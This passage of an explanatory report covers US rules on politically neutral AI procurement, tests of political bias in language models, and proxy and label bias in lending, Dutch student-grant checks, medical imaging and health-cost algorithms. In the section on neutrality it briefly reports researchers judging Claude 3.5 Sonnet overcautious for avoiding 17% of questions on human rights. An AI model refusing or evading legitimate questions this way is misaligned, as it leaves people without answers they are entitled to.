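The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, user guides, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, they can also request system prompts, details of content filters and bias test results.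 Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the office extends it. National security systems are exempt, but the guidance encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides for little scrutiny of existing contracts.

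The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, found it harder to turn the principles into contract terms, and its drafts drew many complaints. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, argued that language models give probabilistic answers and can't be perfectly accurate, and it wanted a standard of commercially reasonable efforts, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

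*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause GSA released at the end of September drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The clause took effect on 19 October as agency policy, and formal rulemaking is still to come. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time.

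Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, could not tell what that phrase covers, and worried that officials might label some content ideological to refuse a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology still saw some room for political pressure, but much less than in the drafts. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

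The executive order still binds agencies, regardless of what the GSA clause leaves out. On 20 October, the Pentagon's head of acquisition policy told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and sent them model contract language they can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

### Approximating political neutrality

Fisher and colleagues doubt that any model could be fully politically neutral. Besides the argument about inaction, they point out that a moderate answer is also a political position, and that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance. A developer's intentions are hard to know and a model's effects are hard to predict, so nobody could confirm that a model was neutral. Like Raz, they conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so.

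Four of the eight approaches apply to a single answer. A model can refuse a political question, say something related without answering it, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its answer as slanted. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat every user alike, match each user's politics, or publish its known leanings. The last applies to the market, where many models with different slants might balance one another.

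Each way of approximating neutrality has drawbacks. Refusing to answer avoids taking a side, but it may keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting all the reasonable views requires deciding which ones are reasonable, and it can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. Treating every user alike and mirroring each user's politics both count as approximations even though they are close to opposites, so a buyer who asks only for a "neutral" model hasn't specified which approximation they want.

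A test in the same paper shows that judgments of neutrality depend on which questions are considered open. Fisher and colleagues turned the articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions and decided that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another model of that period, set out several views in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%, which they considered excessive caution. But the declaration includes a right to paid holidays as well as a ban on slavery. Someone who thinks paid holidays are a matter for political debate would call the cautious answer the neutral one on that article.

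Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes letting the two sides of a controversial topic judge whether an answer fairly includes their view. The best answer is the one with the highest approval, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. If 80% of the left and 40% of the right approve of one answer, and 60% of each approve of another, the second is better by this definition. This makes neutrality something a survey can measure and both sides can check. Somebody must still decide which topics are controversial and who counts as a side, and the definition could favour a comfortable answer over an accurate one if many people on both sides believe something false.

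### Measuring it

Developers have mostly used AI models as judges instead of surveys. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) each describe a company's own test. The Washington Post ran an independent one, which Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

| Test | What it measures | Results |
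|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Signs of bias in answers to about 500 questions, from 0 (none) to 1 | Worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o; GPT-5 models about 30% lower than earlier ones |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Equally good help with opposing requests, over 1,350 pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
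| Schaul, June 2026 | Whose arguments appear in answers to more than two dozen political questions | ChatGPT's model: almost always only the left's; Gemini: both sides' in over 90% of answers |

To test its models for political bias, OpenAI wrote each question in five versions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and had GPT-5 check the answers for five faults, such as giving a personal opinion or covering only one side. The models did well on calm questions, worse on angry ones, and worst on angry liberal ones. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate what it meant by objectivity, and even these did not get a perfect score of zero.

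Anthropic asks a model for the same kind of help from two political sides, for example an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, so Anthropic had GPT-5 repeat part of the grading. The two models agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

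Close agreement between graders doesn't settle what even-handedness is. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was only a remark that the issue was complicated, while Claude failed such pairs for lacking substance, though both followed the same written instructions. Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions, which makes the test the kind of public rule that defenders of neutrality recommend. A rival who dislikes the result can rerun the test or change the standard in the open.

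The Post's results seem to conflict with the companies' own. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias, yet the Post found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question. The results differ partly because OpenAI's percentage covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics. According to 商傳媒's summary, the Post also tested a later model, GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time, both sides' arguments 47% of the time, and never only right-leaning ones. Anthropic's test mainly checks whether a model helps both parties equally well when they ask for an essay. A model can do that and still lean one way when somebody asks it an open question, which is what the Post tested.

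The Post's method of counting left-leaning and right-leaning arguments is also limited, because it can't distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate one when the evidence favours one side. Lacey's distinction applies here too, since a model's answers can follow the evidence impartially without suiting both parties equally.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude 5.5 models had scored 99% on its own test of even-handedness, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, found no statement of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used or what had graded them. It ran 36 pairs of its own through two of the models, with a grader from outside Anthropic, and counted 34 to 36 as even-handed. That is consistent with a high score, but 36 pairs are too few to tell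 99% from 94%. A federal agency would also need to test the version it is going to use, because Anthropic's published standards apply to its own platforms, and customers who build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values.

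## How does a neutral-looking variable come to stand in for a protected attribute?

When a bank deletes the group column from its data, other columns still carry the same information. Barocas and Selbst trace the proxy problem to this redundant encoding. Deleting those columns as well is rarely a simple fix. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes their point that criteria which are "genuinely relevant" to a decision can also be reliable proxies. Income, for example, helps a bank predict repayment, but in many countries it also differs between racial groups. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, adds that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how relevant a feature must be to justify keeping it despite the correlation.

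The best-known cause of redundant encoding is residential segregation. In the first half of the twentieth century, property deeds in many American cities barred black buyers, and the Federal Housing Administration refused to insure mortgages in many black neighbourhoods. Courts stopped enforcing the deeds in 1948, and Congress outlawed housing discrimination in 1968. But many families stayed where they had been able to buy or rent, and those who had been shut out of buying had less wealth to move with. An American address therefore still carries information about race, as does anything that depends on it, such as the local school, the length of a commute or the value of a house. A postcode would carry hardly any information about race in a city where the groups lived side by side.

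Friendships can also stand in for a protected attribute. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites a 2009 study of Facebook, which found that the share of a user's friends who identified as gay men was strongly correlated with that user's own sexual orientation. Friends' profiles could therefore reveal the orientation of a user who had not disclosed it. Purchases can indicate pregnancy because pregnancy changes what people buy. The American retailer Target reportedly used about 25 products to calculate a pregnancy score for its customers.

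A column that carries group information affects a model's predictions only if it also helps the algorithm predict the label. That happens when the labels differ between groups in ways the other features don't explain. For example, if past lenders had treated two racial groups alike, a stand-in for race wouldn't help an algorithm predict their decisions.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank wants to automate its lending and trains a model on 1,000 past applications, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. The figures are invented, and the calculation rests on these assumptions:

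- Half of each group is qualified, so there are 250 qualified applicants in each. (Any other share gives the same percentages, as long as it is equal in both groups.)
- Past lenders turned down everyone who was unqualified. They approved 90% of the qualified applicants in group A and 60% of those in group B, and they ignored where people lived.
- In group A, 80% live in the north, and in group B, 80% live in the south. The shares are the same among qualified and unqualified people.
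- The model sees only qualification and district, and it learns the past approval rate for each combination exactly. New applicants resemble the old ones.

The label is past approval, so it measures what lenders did and not who would have repaid. Among the qualified applicants, the records look like this:

| District | Group A | Group B | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 50 | 180 + 30 = 210 | 210 of 250, or 84% |
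| South | 50 | 200 | 45 + 120 = 165 | 165 of 250, or 66% |

The model will therefore predict an 84% chance of approval for a qualified northerner and 66% for a qualified southerner. District had no influence on the old lenders, but it now changes the model's prediction by 18 percentage points.

The average prediction for qualified applicants in group A is 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 66 = 80.4%. In group B it is 0.2 × 84 + 0.8 × 66 = 69.6%. The difference is 10.8 points, so the model has restored about a third of the 30-point gap without access to the group column.

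A quicker way to calculate the restored gap is 0.6 × 0.6 × 30 = 10.8, where 0.6 reflects that the share of northerners is 60 points higher in group A than in group B. The 0.6 appears twice because the district stands in for group membership twice, first when the algorithm learns from the old records and again when the bank applies the model to new people.

Deleting the group column helped here by removing 19.2 of the 30 points, but it also moved some of the disadvantage onto different people. A qualified southerner from group A drops from 90% to 66%, while a qualified northerner from group B rises from 60% to 84%.

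This assumes that the bank approves people in proportion to their predicted chances, but banks more often set a cut-off. If this one approves everybody with a prediction of at least 70%, it will accept all the qualified northerners and none of the southerners. Then 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 20% in group B get a loan, a gap of 60 points, which is twice the gap the old lenders left. A cut-off of 60% would let in every qualified applicant and close the gap. The harm done by the same proxy therefore depends on the cut-off the bank chooses.

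### Adding more proxies

Suppose the model also has a second proxy of equal strength, such as the applicant's phone network. 80% of group A use one network and 80% of group B use the other, and within each group the choice of network is unrelated to district or qualification.

| Qualified applicants | Group A | Group B | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, first network | 160 | 10 | 144 + 6 = 150 | 150 of 170, or 88.2% |
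| North with second network, or south with first | 80 | 80 | 72 + 48 = 120 | 120 of 160, or 75% |
| South, second network | 10 | 160 | 9 + 96 = 105 | 105 of 170, or 61.8% |

The average prediction is now (160 × 88.2 + 80 × 75 + 10 × 61.8) ÷ 250 = 82.9% for group A and, by the same method, 67.1% for group B. The restored gap has grown to about 15.9 points. It would be about 24 points with five such proxies, and it approaches the full 30 as more are added.

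Weak proxies also add up. A feature that 60% of group A and 40% of group B have restores only 0.2 × 0.2 × 30 = 1.2 points on its own, which few people would worry about. But 25 such features together restore about 17 points, more than district and phone network combined. This total assumes that the features are independent within each group. Real features overlap (people in the same district tend to send their children to the same schools), so each extra column usually adds less than it would here.

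By the same calculation, if a bank removes district from the model with two proxies, the restored gap falls only from 15.9 points to 10.8, because the phone network is still in the model. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), claim more generally that an AI system without access to the most intuitive proxies will find less intuitive ones.

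Some features reveal a person's group only in combination. Suppose half of each racial group lives in the north and half rents. In group A, all the northerners own their homes and all the southerners rent, while in group B, the northerners rent and the southerners own. Neither district nor home ownership alone helps predict someone's race, but together they identify it exactly. Checking each column against race separately would therefore miss the proxy.

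Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found that being single and borrowing for a car could together stand in for being male in a German credit dataset often used for testing. The dataset contained no single women borrowing for a car. If a model approves someone partly for being single and wanting a car loan, its reasons can apply only to men in the dataset, even though gender is not among them. Single women outside this dataset do buy cars, but a model trained on it would have no examples of single women borrowing for one.

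The US Department of Housing and Urban Development once proposed a rule that reflected the single-column view. It would have protected housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected attributes nor "close proxies" for them. According to Xiang (2022), much recent scholarship shows that removing both does little to ensure an unbiased algorithm. Under the proposed rule, a landlord whose screening program used the 25 weak features could have argued that none of them was a close proxy. The department dropped the language about algorithms from the final rule.

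### When the feature matters in its own right

In the loan example, district had no real connection with approval. Many disputed features do have some connection with the outcome, and a model can give them extra weight when the protected attribute is missing. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose a second bank predicts repayment from whether borrowers have savings. In both groups, having savings raises the chance of repaying by 10 percentage points. Among borrowers with savings, and among those without, group A is 20 percentage points more likely to repay than group B, because lenders used to charge group B more interest. The groups are the same size, and 80% of group A has savings, compared with 20% of group B.

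| | True rate, group A | True rate, group B | Prediction without the group column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 90% | 70% | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% |
| No savings | 80% | 60% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64% |

Savings are really worth 10 points, but the model makes them worth 22. The extra 12 points come from the different interest rates the bank charged the two groups, and equal the 20-point difference between the groups multiplied by the 60-point difference in how many people have savings. If the bank now charges everyone the same interest, the reason for those 12 points disappears, but the model will still take them off people without savings, most of whom are in group B.

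Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, address features of this kind, such as postcodes and credit scores, whose use is contentious where the law forbids using race, gender or age. They propose keeping the protected attribute in the data while the algorithm learns, so that savings get their proper weight of 10 points. The bank then makes predictions as if every applicant had the same average group membership. In this example, applicants with savings would get 80% and those without would get 70%. The average gap between the groups' predictions falls from 13.2 points to 6, and the remaining gap reflects only the real difference in savings.

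The bank could eliminate the gap by ignoring savings, but it would lose a feature that helps predict repayment. That is why Pope and Sydnor prefer their method to an outright ban on contentious features. Applied to the first bank, the method would give district no weight, since district gave the old lenders no information, and would predict 75% for every qualified applicant. However, the method requires a record of each past borrower's group, which the bank may not have.

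### Student grants in the Netherlands

A Dutch case shows that proxies can do harm without any machine learning. Students in the Netherlands get a larger grant if they live away from their parents, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to help decide whom to check. The profile used three factors, giving higher scores to vocational students, younger students and students who lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnic origin.

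DUO's employees wrote these rules. The Dutch data protection authority found that they had based the criteria on "experience and common sense", without objective justification, according to DataGuidance. After the program scored everyone, staff reviewed the list and chose which students to investigate. A contractor visited the students' homes, and DUO then decided whether to reclaim money and impose a fine.

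In June 2023 journalists reported on 376 students whose lawyers were defending them against DUO. According to the lawyers, 367 of them had a migration background. The minister stopped the selection method at once. The figure was alarming, but it couldn't establish whom DUO had selected, because students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who pay. DUO therefore commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests systems for bias.

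DUO held no data on students' origins, so PwC, the accountants hired by the education ministry, had to work with figures for whole postcodes. For a follow-up, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), Statistics Netherlands supplied counts of students by origin for 1,401 groups, such as university students aged 19 or 20. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld those for groups of ten people or fewer. The auditors could therefore measure the gaps without guessing anyone's origin or seeing anyone's personal record.

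They then tracked the makeup of the student population through each step of the process. The main figures cover all 248,650 students who received the grant on 1 February 2014. "Non-European" means that the student, or at least one parent, was born outside Europe. The last column compares non-European students' chances with those of students of Dutch origin.

| Step in 2014 | Non-European share | Chance relative to Dutch origin |
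|---|---|---|
| Receiving the grant | 22.0% | |
| High risk according to the profile | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected by staff for a check | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Home visit that found no misuse | | 3.0 times |

Education and distance explain the first increase. Non-European students made up 63.3% of those at the two lowest levels of vocational education and 13.2% of those at university. They made up more than 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because non-European students were older on average and the profile gave older students fewer points, but this didn't cancel out the effect of the other two criteria.

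The proxies also overlapped. At the lowest vocational levels, non-European students made up 57.5% of those who lived close to their parents and 53.5% of those who lived far away. Once DUO knew a student was at one of those levels, distance from the parents' home added little information about origin. In the invented loan example, by contrast, the second proxy was as informative as the first.

Most of the disparity arose after the program had finished. Among students the profile had marked as high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select a non-European student as one of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it didn't investigate how the bias arose at this stage. The staff's instructions may have contributed, because they excluded student houses from visits, which spares whoever tends to live there. Staff also considered whether a student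 had registered at a relative's address and how many people shared the floor space, and each of these criteria could be another proxy.

In 2019 the profile looked fair by the same measure, with non-European students 0.9 times as likely as Dutch-origin students to be placed in the high-risk categories. The main reason was that DUO often had no address for the parents of students who had immigrated themselves, so it couldn't calculate a distance and put these students in a category for unknown risk. Dutch-born children of non-European immigrants were still over-represented among the high-risk students. Staff still selected non-European students 3.6 times as often, so an auditor who had looked only at the program's output would have missed the problem.

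The audit could not establish whether non-European students misused the grant more often than others, because heavier checking uncovers more misuse in any group and DUO's random samples were too small. Those samples could still be used to test the criteria. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter to parliament, reports that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. It was a bit like savings in the example above, in that it had a real but limited link to the outcome and also carried information about origin.

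### What the Dutch government did

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. In October, a court in Overijssel threw out the evidence in one student's case because DUO had obtained it through a discriminatory selection. Two weeks later, the minister announced that DUO would cancel every fine and grant repayment that had resulted from the method since 2012. This affects about 10,000 students and costs more than €47 million, excluding administrative costs. The minister acknowledged that some of the money will go to students who really cheated. Without the evidence from the visits, nobody can tell which students did.

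In April 2026 the state also accepted liability for damages. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) sets out offers of €500 each for about 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest for about 10,000 who had a visit and a penalty. Students in the second group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The ministry expects the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030.

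DUO has picked students for checks at random since June 2023. In a pilot, it asked a random group for proof of where they lived, such as a rental contract, and a large share sent it. DUO will make these requests a regular part of its checks, before more intrusive steps such as a home visit.

Whether DUO should return to risk profiles is still in dispute. In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services. It warned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a forbidden distinction, according to Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026). A week later, Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering OCW 2026* (2026) described the ministry's work on a new risk model that is meant to be effective without discriminating, even indirectly. The ministry admits that it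 lacks enough clean data on past checks to validate one. This is partly because the old method checked a skewed selection of students, whose results are a poor guide to all the others.

### Race in medical images

DUO's three criteria were visible, so anyone with the right figures could compare them with origin. But in some data, the proxy has no column of its own. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone, which radiologists can't do. On chest X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

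The team tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and the pattern of diseases with 0.61. The models could still predict race from images of different parts of the body and from images that the team had blurred or stripped of their coarse detail, so a hospital that wanted to remove information about race from its X-rays would not have known what to delete.

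Later research found part of the answer in how hospitals take the X-rays. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, showed with two widely used datasets that technical settings for taking and processing the images affect which race a model predicts. This was partly because the datasets contained differences in how hospitals had X-rayed patients of different races. As with the pneumonia model that relied on hospital marks, the information came from how the image was made as well as from the patient's body. Lotter does not claim that the settings explain everything, and other causes probably contribute.

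A model trained to find disease doesn't necessarily use race just because a model can be trained to predict it. But Lotter also adjusted for the technical differences, without using patients' race, and this reduced a known tendency of diagnostic models to miss disease more often in underserved groups. So at least some of that harm came from imaging differences that a hospital can correct.

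## What happens when the recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the one that matters?

A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need help may train a model on spending, because its data records spending but not need. However good its features are, the model will then predict which patients will cost the most, and they are not always the ones who most need help.

Need is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement.

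| Construct | Common measurement | What else affects the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical need | Spending on care | Access to care |
| Offending | Arrests | Where the police patrol, and wrongful arrests |
| Merit at work | Supervisors' ratings | Supervisors' prejudices |
| Good teaching | Changes in pupils' test scores | Pupils' lives outside the classroom |

Replacing a supervisor's opinion with a recorded fact doesn't necessarily remove bias. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that counts employees as good if they are rarely late. Lateness is easy to record accurately, but if immigrants tend to live farther from work and so are late more often, this label puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better.

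A measurement can also be wrong when every entry is accurate. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system totalled each claimant's pay over a rolling month. Someone paid a monthly wage of £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits.

### Equal need, unequal spending

Suppose a hospital has 50 patients in each of two groups, and that treating an illness properly costs $2,000 per patient a year. Patients in group A get all the care they need, while those in group B get three-quarters of the care they need because they live farther from clinics and find it harder to take time off work.

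| Illnesses | Patients in each group | Cost per patient, group A | Cost per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | 10 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | 10 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 2 | 10 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 | 10 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

The hospital has 30 places on a care programme and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted costs, using a model that predicts every patient's cost exactly. The model doesn't need a group column, because last year's bills already reflect who got less care. The places go first to the group A patients with five illnesses, then to the group A patients with four, and then to the group B patients with five. Group A gets 20 places and group B gets 10. If the hospital had ranked patients by number of illnesses and drawn lots to break ties, each group would have got 15 on average.

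An auditor who compared the predictions with actual costs would find no error for either group. The problem shows up only when the auditor compares the health of patients with the same predicted cost. Among patients with a predicted cost of $6,000, those in group A have three illnesses and those in group B have four. Improving the cost predictions can't fix this, because they are already perfect.

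### The health-cost algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported this pattern in a commercial product. Health systems used the product to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The paper doesn't name the product's maker, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the company as Optum. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

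The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, its label and the patients' later health, which outside auditors seldom get. The inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The label was total spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

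At equal scores, Black and White patients had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' averaged $4,995. Their health differed much more. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Doctors might diagnose one group more readily, which would skew these counts, but test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score.

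Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients' care. Less of their care came from surgeons and specialists, and more came from emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including trouble arranging transport and childcare, doctors' prejudices, and patients' distrust of doctors. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to other doctors.

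The paper gives two estimates of how many more Black patients a fairer algorithm would select. The larger one comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so the original 17.7% could have looked generous if health was ignored. But the swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, so a hospital couldn't expect the same result from retraining.

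For the other estimate, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, using patients kept out of the training data.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
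| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the patients selected accounted for less of total spending. Whether that is a loss depends on what the programme is for. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since saving money was part of the aim. They add that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises, and increase some other kinds of spending.

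Doctors who saw the scores corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if people with the same score had been enrolled at random, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same features and training process but used a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

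### Since 2019

The day after the study came out, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company. They told the company to prove that the algorithm wasn't racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Predicting patients' medical expenses is still a common way to choose people for these programmes, according to *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024). *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) describes similar practice in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, where risk scores typically predict either costs or hospital use. Neither paper counted how many programmes do this. The government also uses algorithms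 to pay private insurers under Medicare Advantage, a scheme that spends more than $450 billion a year. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) proposes two algorithms to make the scheme's spending on minority patients fairer.

Sheth and colleagues also question the assumption, behind both the cost label and the chronic-conditions label, that the patients in greatest need will benefit most. A comatose patient on a ventilator is very ill but can't make use of a care coordinator, while someone who has just started taking insulin can.

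One study compared two ways of ranking 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. One set of clinics ranked patients by their predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. The other switched to ranking them by how much the programme was predicted to reduce such visits. Patients at the clinics that switched had about 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patients a month than expected from the comparison with the other clinics. This is promising, but the clinics weren't randomly assigned, and the researchers have ties to Waymark, the company that ran the programme and earns its fees from the savings. Hospital visits are also an outcome proxy for health, and someone who can't get to a hospital will have no visits, however sick they are.

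### Arrests and offending

COMPAS, the reoffending score, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Like the parole board's reconvictions, this label includes mistakes and misses some crimes, as Jacobs and Wallach point out. There is evidence that these errors don't fall on everyone equally, which makes them matter more. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a study of Seattle, where police concentrated on particular areas and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at higher rates than white people who did. Another study estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police ticketed equal amounts of it at different rates in different neighbourhoods.

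Their own, less intuitive result is that an extra feature can make decisions worse when the label is biased. Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting the algorithm to ignore the useless ones.

In an invented example, two districts each have 1,000 residents, the same 500 of whom commit an offence every year. The police catch 60% of offenders in one district and 20% in the other. Being caught one year doesn't change an offender's chance of being caught the next.

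| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 500 | 500 |
| Residents with an arrest last year | 300 | 100 |
| Residents without one | 700 | 900 |
| Offenders among those without one | 200 (29%) | 400 (44%) |
| Arrests this year among those without one last year | 120 (17%) | 80 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence in the heavily policed district, because the police there catch most offenders. Residents with clean records there are therefore less likely to offend than residents with clean records in the other district. They are still more likely to be arrested this year, so a model trained on arrests, with district as an input, will rank them as higher risk.

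Suppose the city has 1,100 places on a crime-prevention course. If it uses a model based only on past arrests, it offers places to the 400 people with an arrest and to 700 chosen at random from the 1,600 without one. This reaches about 662 offenders on average. Adding the district to the model makes it better at predicting arrests, but the 700 places then go to everyone without an arrest in the heavily policed district, and the course reaches only 600 offenders.

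Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this more generally. If, among people who are alike in all the other features, an extra feature goes with a higher label but a lower true outcome, or the reverse, then leaving it out reduces the average squared error in predicting the true outcome. The proof assumes that the feature has a straight-line effect on the prediction. If the label's errors are random noise, the usual advice holds and more features help. The district also belongs in the model if offending itself differs enough between districts. A developer can check how a feature relates to arrests but not to offending, which nobody has recorded.

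The researchers tried this on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They had data on later arrests but not later offences, so they simulated the offences under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location improved the predictions when people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while including it helped when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to. The simulations can't establish which assumption is true of that county.

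Health data allow a firmer test because they include both costs and illnesses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released to train two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and also more Black patients. A hospital that has only a cost label could therefore improve its choices by dropping past costs from the features.

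*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) reworks the arrest example, confirms that extra features can do harm, and suggests another remedy, which is to model how arrests depend on both behaviour and neighbourhood instead of treating an arrest as the behaviour itself. The developer can then keep neighbourhood as a feature, but still has to make assumptions about how the police work.

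### Comparing three faults in the data

A paper from July 2025, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compares label bias with two other faults: too few examples of a group, and inputs that are strong proxies for membership in it. The paper uses seven datasets that are popular in fairness research. Five are tables about income, reoffending, local crime rates, employment and credit, and two are sets of images, one of chest X-rays and one of skin conditions. It uses the income data twice, once for gender and once for marital status, for eight comparisons in total.

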